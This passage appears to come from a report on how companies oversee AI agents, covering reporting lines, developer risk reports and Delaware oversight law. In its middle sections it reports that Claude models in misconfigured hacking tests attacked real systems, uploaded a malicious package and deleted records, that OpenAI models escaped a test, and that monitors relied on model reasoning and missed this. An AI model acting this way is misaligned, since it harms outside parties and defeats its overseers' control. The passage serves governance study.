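**Independent staff may lack the skill to challenge the engineers.** Schuett reports this criticism of second-line departments and notes that few people know both AI and internal audit. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three American bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, states that the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organisation. It also calls for reviewers with expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed. The guidance excludes AI agents, but the principle should apply to them too. A reviewer without expertise will miss the fault in the invoice agent, and an expert who isn't independent may find it and keep quiet. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining an internal head of audit with outside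 specialists, which is probably the easiest way for a company of the wholesaler's size to get both expertise and independence.

**Independent staff depend on the deployers' logs.** If the finance department's system records each payment but not the delivery note the agent compared it with, nobody outside the department can find a mismatch. The oversight staff should therefore decide what the agents record, read the raw logs rather than summaries, and choose their own samples. Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information auditors might see: organisation charts and policies, internal reports, staff interviews and incident records, and technical material such as logs and code. With only the charts and policies, an auditor could confirm that the wholesaler has a monthly payment check, but not that the check works. Technical access improves the audit but makes a leak more damaging,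 so the paper suggests safeguards such as time limits and closed rooms for reading sensitive files.

**Independent review slows the work.** Schuett accepts this and estimates that an internal audit function might have delayed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 by further weeks or months. But the right to inform the board doesn't include the power to veto decisions. The wholesaler's oversight staff could report the three payments while the invoice agent kept paying under its existing ceiling. The only decision they might delay is whether to quadruple that ceiling.

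**Scrutiny can make people less open.** *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes projects in which teams thought the auditors' scrutiny unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and tightened their scrutiny, which made the teams more defensive still. Working Capital Review similarly concludes from the MIT article that an aggressive audit team can't make up for information that project staff withhold. This objection is the hardest to answer, because an independent route works poorly when the people closest to the agent stop volunteering what they know. For example, the accounts manager won't do another spot check if the auditors treat the first as an admission of fault.

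The argument still supports giving officers a second reporting route that doesn't depend on the deployers' goodwill, but only as a check on the first route, not a replacement for it. Neither route helps if nobody acts on the news, and executives often ignore bad news when they receive it, according to the same summary of the MIT article.

### Evidence from banks

Nobody seems to have compared the four arrangements by outcome, such as how many agent failures each one catches. In 2022, Schuett found no high-quality study, in any industry, of whether the three lines model reduces risk. There is some weak evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units did, though their perceptions may have been wrong.

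The nearest evidence on reporting lines comes from banks in the financial crisis. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) collected governance data from the 2006 filings of 372 US banks, though some measures were available for only a smaller group. They compared the banks' share returns and return on equity from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than the others, which in that period mostly meant losing less. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Most of the other risk governance features they tested made no significant difference.

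This supports the argument for independence, since chief executives have an interest in growth that risk chiefs may have to oppose. But a cautious board might both ask the risk chief to report to it directly and avoid risky mortgages, in which case the reporting line didn't cause the better result. Only 49 of the 372 banks had a risk chief among their top executives, so the comparison may involve few banks. Bad loans also build up over years, while an invoice agent's errors may not.

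Aebi and colleagues also point out that in good years a powerful risk chief can make a bank look worse than its rivals, because the bank forgoes profits that they are still collecting. Independent oversight of an agent fleet will likewise look like a waste of money if the fleet hasn't yet had a serious accident.

A company can combine Whelan's single executive with the three lines. The chief risk officer can be the one executive who answers for AI risk, so that the accounts manager knows whom to tell, while the head of internal audit still reports separately to the board. A company with no chief risk officer could give the job to its general counsel, and one with no internal auditors could pay an outside firm to test the fleet and report to a non-executive director. This suggestion is a judgement based on the weak points above and the bank results, and nobody has tested it on agents.

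### A security chief who also runs agents

Suppose the wholesaler's security chief introduces an agent that reads security alerts and closes the ones it rates as harmless. The security chief now owns the agent, runs the system that monitors it and writes the report on how well it works. If the agent wrongly closes one alert in fifty, the only people who could notice work for the security chief, who would be embarrassed by the finding.

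Risk departments have the same problem. IBM Promontory's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* (2026) describes how risk staff at banks and insurers use agents to combine risk data and spot early warnings, and must also challenge the agents the rest of the company runs. The paper recommends applying the existing three lines of defense more strictly instead of creating a new structure for AI. That is reasonable for a bank with hundreds of risk staff, but a smaller company may have nobody to spare for this work.

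The problem is worse when one officer is responsible for both providing AI and controlling its risks. Akira Bell is chief information officer and chief information security officer at Mathematica, a research firm. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?* (2026), Bell says colleagues want her to make AI easy to use and also take responsibility for the risk, and that the two can't coexist. She worried less about open disputes than about staff quietly working around the rules, so the firm stopped calling its rules "governance" and presented them as help. The change may have made staff more cooperative, but it doesn't give the firm anyone to check Bell's own decisions.

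The security chief should still own the alert agent, because nobody else knows enough to run it. Somebody outside the security department should test it and report the result to the board. The tester doesn't need to know how to run the agent. For example, a member of the risk staff could have an outside firm plant 50 alerts that should stay open and count how many the agent closes. The security chief may add comments to the report but shouldn't edit it. If the company has no risk staff, the finance department could test the alert agent and the security department could test the invoice agent, though each would have a reason to be lenient with the other.

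### A legal chief who wants to keep findings privileged

Legal privilege normally lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice from an opponent in a lawsuit. A general counsel has good reason to want this protection for the accounts manager's finding. If a supplier or shareholder later sues, a memo stating that the agent wrongly releases 3% of its payments could be the best evidence against the company. Privilege can also make staff franker, since an engineer may admit to a lawyer what they wouldn't put in a monthly report.

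The drawback is that fewer people may read the finding, because wide circulation can weaken the claim to confidentiality. The general counsel might take over the inquiry, tell the accounts manager to stop writing emails about it, and give the board a short oral summary. The board would hear the finding, possibly in softened form, but the engineers who could repair the agent might never see the three cases, and the risk staff couldn't compare October with November. Schuett counts lawyers as second line when they only advise and have no power to decide. A general counsel who decides who may read a finding is doing more than advising, and controls the reporting line.

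This secrecy also protects less than it seems to. In American law, privilege covers what the client and lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). An opponent could still obtain the payment logs and the three delivery notes, whatever the lawyers wrote about them.

Hiring an expert through a law firm doesn't always keep the expert's report secret either. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach, although the bank's outside lawyers had overseen the work. The bank had claimed a related protection for documents prepared for litigation. The court found that the bank would have wanted a similar report for business reasons anyway, and noted that the bank had shared the report with dozens of employees, several regulators and its accountant.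 The rules differ outside the United States. In European Union competition investigations, for instance, a company's communications with its in-house lawyers aren't protected.

So the wholesaler should keep two documents. The routine report would state how many payments the manager checked, how many failed and what the finance department has done since. It would go to everyone who needs it and be written soberly, since a court may read it one day. A separate memo from the general counsel would discuss whether the company is liable and whom it must tell, and would go only to the people who need that advice. The general counsel could correct legal conclusions in the routine report but couldn't withhold its facts.

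If the general counsel blocks the report anyway, the accounts manager needs somewhere else to report the problem. Schuett proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers because it is independent of management but inside the company, so staff can report to it without exposing confidential material to outsiders. The auditors could then report the three payments to the directors, who may have a legal duty to keep a working reporting system.

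## How AI developers report on their own agents

Companies that develop AI models also use agents heavily to write code and do research. Their leaders have the same problem as the wholesaler's directors, and some have published rules for reporting bad news about their models to senior leaders.

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has some of the most detailed rules. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon or sabotaging the company's safety research. It does not cover smaller harms such as a forged invoice, but other companies could use the same procedure to report on whatever risks they choose.

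### From the specialists to the board

Anthropic has committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models. It also covers models that only Anthropic's staff use, if they could pose much greater risks than earlier reports described, either through misalignment (acting against their developers' intentions) or by automating research. If Anthropic finds such a model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of the risk.

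Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues check it for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or deployment it concerns may go ahead. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect and can remove a majority of its directors, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (2026).

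Sending the criticism along with the report is a good rule and takes almost no extra work. Directors who see only a finished report can't tell which points the staff disputed. If the wholesaler had this rule, its directors would read the accounts manager's objections as well as the finance director's figures.

The two executives can approve a report alone unless what the policy calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, in which case the board and the trust must approve it too. In this kind of analysis, Anthropic would argue that it should go ahead with a dangerous model because other developers' models pose much the same danger. The extra approval is sensible, since a company under competitive pressure can use this argument to excuse almost anything.

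At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full text of the report. Some of them will know the facts firsthand, which makes it harder for the executives to leave out something important. All staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions, and Anthropic has to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

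Anthropic's staff can report suspected violations of the policy, anonymously or not, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets a quarterly account of all complaints, including unsubstantiated ones, and prompt notice of any substantiated complaint that involves a material safety risk. Since February 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026). Other companies could use the same arrangement for complaints about a general counsel who withholds bad news.

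### Approvers who also decide on deployment

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is good enough, and they also decide whether to deploy the model. The equivalent at the wholesaler would be the finance director approving both the report on the invoice agent and the increase in its ceiling. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the officer's post to an insider, Jared Kaplan, who is a co-founder and its chief science officer.

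Having executives sign the reports helps hold them accountable. They can't claim later that nobody told them about a risk, and they have the authority to act on what they read. If a separate department approved the reports, the chief executive might treat them as that department's business. But executive approval doesn't give the directors a source of information that the executives don't control.

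The directors' main protection is the rule on marginal risk, but whether it applies depends on the executives' own rating. If they rate the risk as low, they don't need to argue that competitors are just as dangerous, so the decision stays with them. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, and presumably whether an argument played a "major role". A board shouldn't have to rely on the two executives' restraint, though nothing suggests that they have ever lowered a rating to keep control.

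Outside review could make up for this, but the policy requires Anthropic to get one only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and, in its public version, omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the August report, notes that the trustees hadn't used this power and thinks they should next time.

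The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, so it exercises its power through the directors it elects. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic revealed in the filing for its stock market listing that its board has a safety and risk committee. The committee's two members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

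An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. The firm could find that a report reached the trustees late, but it doesn't assess whether the report's rating was right. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that the Risk Reports make the company more transparent but still rely largely on what it chooses to disclose about itself.

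### What the August 2026 report disclosed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, the first under the new policy, rated the risk of sabotage by the company's own models as "very low but not negligible". The next *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026 with information up to 15 July, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Anthropic attributed the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

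Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". He was inclined to say "medium", and he doubts that anyone has strictly defined these words. A director who compares the two reports can therefore tell that the company is more worried than before, but not how much more.

The report also revealed that Anthropic had a model it didn't plan to release, called Model 2, which was somewhat more capable than its best public model at the time. Staff used it heavily for coding, other agentic work and generating data. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement.

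Anthropic now reviews a new model before staff can use it widely. Mowshowitz welcomes this review but says it is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among the people most involved. Much of the evidence also comes from earlier versions of the model. He argues that if internal use poses the greatest danger, the main review should come before it. That would slow down research, but the review before internal use is the one that matters to anyone responsible for a company's own agents.

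Some of the disclosures were embarrassing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the exchanges took place over eleven months, and that Anthropic lowered a safety verdict it had given itself in February. Mowshowitz also lists a case in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. He had been sceptical of the reports but changed his mind because Anthropic didn't have to reveal most of this. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but that review is hardly independent because Anthropic made Claude.

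Outsiders have also criticised the reasoning. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as "very low", but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support this rating. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had seen material that the public hadn't. METR (2026) then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines discussed. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), METR later questioned the method of a Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low.

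### The incidents that nobody noticed

The incidents behind the new rating took place in tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access. In four cases, Claude models attacked real systems.

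Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

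Anthropic started its search in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts of what Claude had done in runs where it might have reached the internet. It found three incidents that no routine report had picked up, and Anthropic announced them on 30 July.

Anthropic explained in a later assessment that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. The fourth incident was among them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

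The fourth incident dates from January 2026. A month later, Anthropic published the Risk Report that focused on Claude Opus 4.6 and rated the risk of sabotage as very low. The executives who approved it didn't know that an early version of the same model had broken into other people's computers. A reporting procedure can work at every step and still produce a rating that leaves out the most important fact. Similar incidents were enough to raise the rating in August, so this one might well have changed it in February.

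Reading a small sample of transcripts wouldn't have helped much. The four incidents involved seven test runs. If each run left one transcript and reviewers had read a random 1% of all transcripts, they would have had about a 7% chance of seeing at least one of the seven.

In a follow-up letter, the office of Representative Greg Casar listed questions that Anthropic hadn't fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. There were others, and a company that reports incidents quickly will often have to correct its count. Officers should therefore ask how the search worked as well as what it found.

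Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. It told Congress much the same in a letter that it later walked back. Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the letter in a list of complaints, and that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled it better. After researchers altered the evidence and reran the models, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless. It regretted relying on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. When Anthropic tried one of its newer monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 transcript, the program also relied on the model's reasoning, classified the environment as simulated and raised no alarm.

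### What management paused

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the response. The company stopped outside partners' hacking tests on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Meanwhile it built a program that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. By the end of August both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk training tasks were still awaiting human review.

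Partners now have to check before each test that the environment is sealed. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("don't access the internet") instead of claims ("you have no internet access"), because a claim can turn out to be false and leave the model with no instruction to follow.

Anthropic made its largest reassignment of staff before it knew of the incidents. In early April it decided that its use of agents was growing faster than its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Also in April, the company froze changes to its training tasks and found problems with over 10% of the tasks.

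Management had acted early and on a large scale, but it had looked mainly at agents doing everyday work inside the company. By its own account, it overlooked tests, especially those run by other organisations. Monitoring had also produced some correct warnings about flawed training tasks, which human reviewers dismissed as false alarms. More engineers would not have fixed either problem unless someone had asked which agents were not being monitored.

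Anthropic has since put off the first stage of training for its next major model from November 2026 to January 2027 and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. A delay of at least six weeks is a significant disadvantage in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so it is better evidence of the company's priorities than a rating in a report.

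### How other developers divide the decision

OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly than Anthropic does. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides and may reject the advice. The board's safety committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. But the leadership appoints the members of the group that advises it.

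Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind sends the plan for a model that comes close to a dangerous level of ability to internal committees, such as its AGI Safety Council, for a decision. A revision in September 2025 extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research.

| Developer | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Part played by the board |
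| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Specialists and internal critics | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards; must approve with the trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Can review and reverse decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety specialists | Internal councils | No specific part in the framework |

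xAI, the developer of the Grok models, planned in its framework of August 2025 to name an owner for each major risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. That resembles the named owner of an agent. Its founder, Elon Musk, has also said that xAI has no safety department because everyone is responsible for safety, as Mowshowitz recalls. These two ideas don't fit together well, because a risk that belongs to everyone has no owner.

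In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria in four areas, which were finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and risk governance. The governance criteria included a named owner for each major risk, clear rules for deciding whether to go ahead, an executive risk officer, people who can challenge management, internal and external audit, and oversight by the board. Anthropic had the highest total score at 35%, OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the lowest score was 8%. A company that combined the best practices already in use would have scored 52%.

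These scores rate written commitments, and several companies have since replaced the versions that were scored. The scores are useful to a board that wants a checklist, but they don't measure whether companies keep their commitments. The company with the best score took seven months to find out that one of its models had attacked strangers' computers.

According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published anything about how they review the records of their internal agents afterwards, and neither has published enough for others to judge how well these reviews work.

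### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have begun to let outsiders assess the agents they use internally. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could have passages removed from the published version, so METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, it omitted nothing important to its conclusions.

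In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have less freedom to publish. METR has a separate eight-week agreement for the hacking incidents. This agreement can be extended and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators.

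OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names the organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. METR has also tested how well Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their agents and found weaknesses at both.

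The comparison with bank examiners is somewhat too favourable, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas a developer can let its agreement with assessors lapse. The assessors therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this for formal reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on such companies. According to Mathur, Amodei wants a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let regulators block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.

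For now, the American government relies on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September. The companies have until 31 December to set up their safety teams and hire auditors, but minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported on 3 December. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

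## What the law expects senior officers to know and act on

Most of the AI developers' reporting rules are voluntary, but company law makes directors and officers personally responsible for trying to learn of serious problems and responding to them. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, has the most detailed case law on this duty of oversight. If the wholesaler is a Delaware company, its directors and officers owe this duty to the company, so any damages would go to the company and not to a customer whose address the agent gave away.

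The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder can sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), but must first ask the board to act or show that the board can't judge the request impartially, usually because too many directors would probably be liable themselves. Many cases end at this stage. When deciding this question, the court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so a claim that survives is still unproven.

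### The two ways to fail

Lawyers call these suits Caremark claims, after a 1996 case about a health care company. According to Ervine's *Duty of Oversight* (2026), the judge in that case described the theory behind them as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

The Delaware Supreme Court set the current test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach their duty of oversight if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, they breach it only if they know they aren't doing their job. In *Stone*, a bank had paid $50 million in penalties after failing to report suspicious transactions, but its directors won because the bank had a reasonable system and they had no warning that it wasn't working.

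The wholesaler's directors would risk the first kind of claim if they had never arranged to receive any reports about the agents, and the second if they read that the customer agent was leaking data and did nothing about it.

### Risks central to the business

A company can have plenty of procedures and still have no reporting system in this sense. *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* (McCormick, 2025), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, explains how the state's Supreme Court reached this conclusion in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. It had a sanitation manual, a procedure for complaints and a head of plant operations who reported to the chief executive, and both men regularly reported to the board. The lower court thought this was enough, but the Supreme Court disagreed because no committee or routine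 required management to tell the board about food safety, so directors heard about it only when management chose to tell them.

A board must therefore at least try to set up its own system for hearing about the company's central compliance risks. Food safety is one for an ice cream maker, and patient records probably are for a hospital if an agent handles them, but invoice matching probably isn't one for the wholesaler. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professor Pierluigi Matera, argues that AI becomes a central risk when a company relies on it to obey the law, as when a bank uses it to detect money laundering.

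Boeing faced both kinds of claim after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let both claims proceed, according to LexPlug's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The board had discussed the first crash but decided against an internal investigation. The parties settled for $237.5 million and changes that included a board committee on aircraft safety. Jenner & Block's *The Duty of Directors and Officers to Respond to Red Flags* concludes from the case that one striking warning can be enough, even if it doesn't concern a central risk.

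### How the duty extends to officers

These cases concerned directors, but *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (Laster, 2023) held that officers owe the duty too. Goodwin (2023) calls it the first Delaware decision to hold this expressly. Shareholders had accused the company's global head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself.

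Laster reasoned that directors depend on officers for information, so a board couldn't do its job if officers had no duty to gather information and pass it on. An officer must make a good-faith effort to set up an information system for their own field, and must either deal with warnings or report them to somebody more senior. The finance chief is responsible for finance and the chief legal officer for law, while the chief executive and the chief compliance officer are probably responsible for the whole company. The head of sales isn't responsible for legal reporting, but no officer can ignore credible information that the company is breaking the law, even if it falls outside their field.

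An officer can be liable when the directors aren't, for example if the board reasonably believed that the officer had set up a reporting system. In the McDonald's case, Laster refused to dismiss the claim against the head of human resources in January 2023 and dismissed the claims against the directors in March.

This part of the law is less settled than the rest. Jenner & Block notes that the Delaware Supreme Court has not directly addressed officers' duty. According to National Law Review, a court later distinguished the McDonald's ruling and refused to turn bad faith into a "general morality code" that covers any harassment by an officer.

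### Why carelessness is not enough

Suppose the wholesaler's security chief skims a report and misses the line about leaked addresses. The company could dismiss the chief for this carelessness, but it isn't a breach of the duty of oversight. To prove a breach, a plaintiff has to show bad faith, meaning that the officer knew of a duty to act and consciously ignored it. Even gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, isn't enough.

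Laster sets out the arguments for a stricter rule. Officers work full time, know their field far better than directors do, and earn large salaries for running it. The arguments against a stricter rule are that judges are poor at assessing business decisions, and that a decision that went wrong looks worse afterwards than it did at the time. A large company's loss can also be far more than any individual could pay, and capable people might refuse the job. Delaware's courts usually find the arguments against a stricter rule more convincing.

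The choice matters in practice because a company's charter can waive some liability. A Delaware company can waive directors' liability for carelessness but not for bad faith. Since August 2022 it has been able to give officers a similar waiver, though not for claims that belong to the company, which include most oversight claims. The bad-faith requirement is therefore an officer's main protection on the merits.

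It also protects an officer who honestly tries to fix a problem and fails. If the security chief narrows the customer agent's access but the leak continues because an engineer made a mistake, the chief has still responded to the problem.

### What counts as a red flag

In an oversight claim, the term "red flag" covers far fewer warning signs than it does in ordinary speech, as Boeing's shareholders found when they sued again over an accident in January 2024. A panel covering an unused door came off a 737 at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Eight people had minor injuries.

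Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the shareholders' case on 13 August. Their complaint had devoted 95 pages to reports that the board had received about manufacturing problems, and treated nearly every one as a red flag. The board's safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and Zurn declined to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) summarises the decision as three tests: a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage to the company, the defendants must consciously ignore it, and it must closely relate to the harm that followed.

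Many of Boeing's reports failed the first test because they concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce and late parts, and directors have wide discretion over such risks. Others concerned tools or debris left in aircraft, which nobody had linked to the missing bolts. Zurn called the remaining reports "yellow flags".

By these standards, the three mismatched payments at the wholesaler are a yellow flag. The company may be losing money, but it isn't clearly breaking the law, and the accounts manager is looking into it. A series of emails in which the customer agent reveals other people's addresses is much closer to a red flag, because it may well breach privacy law. If the officers do nothing and a regulator later fines the company for the same leak, the facts would probably meet all three tests.

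The Boeing ruling is lenient about slow progress. Workers had been certifying manufacturing steps incorrectly at a steady rate from 2021 to 2023, and management had told the board that its efforts had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn saw no red flag because management was still working on the problem. Officers who read in every report that corrective action continues may therefore be legally safe even if nobody has fixed the agent.

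### The Teligent case

The ruling on Teligent, a maker of generic drugs, is more useful to officers because the judge considered three of the company's officers separately. Between 2016 and 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company nine letters about its manufacturing. Teligent needed the FDA's approval to sell its products, yet no board committee was in charge of compliance with FDA rules. The minutes of 30 audit committee meetings don't mention the subject. The company went bankrupt in October 2021.

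In September 2016, days after an inspection, the chief executive suggested adding a slide about it to the board's presentation. The chief scientific officer disagreed, replying that formal slides would imply that they knew exactly where they were going and that "we need to be aligned on what we say". Neither the slides nor the minutes mention the inspection. The board's first recorded discussion of the FDA's concerns came over a year later, when the chief executive said he didn't expect any effect on future approvals.

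McCormick reached a different result for each group of defendants.

| Defendants | Missing-system claim | Ignored-warning claim | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | Goes ahead | Dismissed | They had no system, so it was hard to infer that clear warnings had reached them |
| Chief executive and chief scientific officer, as officers | Not decided separately | Goes ahead | They plausibly knew of the warnings and failed to report them |
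| Chief financial officer | Dismissed | Dismissed | FDA compliance wasn't his field, and the plaintiff didn't link what he withheld to any harm |

The finance chief had not acted on a suggestion to widen the audit committee's remit, and the plaintiff accused him of hiding how much the company had paid a consultant. But the plaintiff didn't claim that the consultant's bills would have alerted the board to the manufacturing problems.

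Teligent's directors avoided one claim because management had kept them poorly informed, but they faced another for allowing this. A board that prefers not to know about its AI agents therefore risks a similar claim.

The two sides still dispute the facts. In August, McCormick (2026) refused to let the remaining defendants in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner* seek a decision without a trial, except on whether part of the claim was filed too late.

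Boeing's defendants won and most of Teligent's didn't, but the Boeing case was harder to bring. Teligent's bankruptcy administrator sued as the company, so there was no board to ask first, and had management's emails. To sue without asking the board, Boeing's shareholders had to show that the directors were probably liable. They failed, so Zurn dismissed the claims against 13 officers without examining what each had done. In practice, an officer's best protection may be a board that doesn't want to sue, and the officer loses that protection if the company goes bankrupt.

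### Three officers who each see part of a failure

No court has decided a case like the following one, so conclusions about it are inferences from the McDonald's and Teligent rulings. Over ten weeks, the wholesaler's customer agent sends 400 customers somebody else's address and order history. In the second week, the security chief sees in the logs that the agent opens about 30 customer files in each conversation, although it needs only one. The general counsel receives complaints from six customers, pays each $500 and closes the complaints. The chief risk officer learns that nobody tested the agent for leaks before it went live. A regulator then fines the company, and several large customers leave.

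The general counsel is in the weakest position. Six similar complaints are credible information that the company may be breaking privacy law, and legal compliance is the counsel's own field. Paying the customers doesn't address the cause. If the counsel understood this and told neither the engineers nor the board, the case against the counsel would be much like the one against Teligent's chief executive. If the counsel honestly believed the complaints were six unrelated slips, the mistake would be careless but not in bad faith.

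The security chief saw a weak control, which doesn't prove that anybody's data had leaked. An order to narrow the agent's access would probably be a sufficient response, even if it failed. An email advising colleagues to keep the matter off the board's slides until they knew more would be dangerous, even if it sounded reasonable at the time, as the chief scientific officer's reply at Teligent did.

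A missing test is a yellow flag, so a claim that the chief risk officer ignored a warning would be weak. But the officer's responsibilities probably cover the whole company, as a chief compliance officer's do, so the greater danger is a claim that nobody had made any effort to bring such findings together.

A court wouldn't normally hold an officer responsible for what only the other officers had seen, which could tempt officers to learn as little as possible about one another's fields. Laster accepts that a board can tailor its officers' duties, so the board can remove this temptation by making one executive responsible for AI risk. That executive also takes on the legal duty that goes with the job, and should insist on access to the logs, complaints and test results.

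### Whether agents make these claims easier to bring

As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how such a claim would fare.

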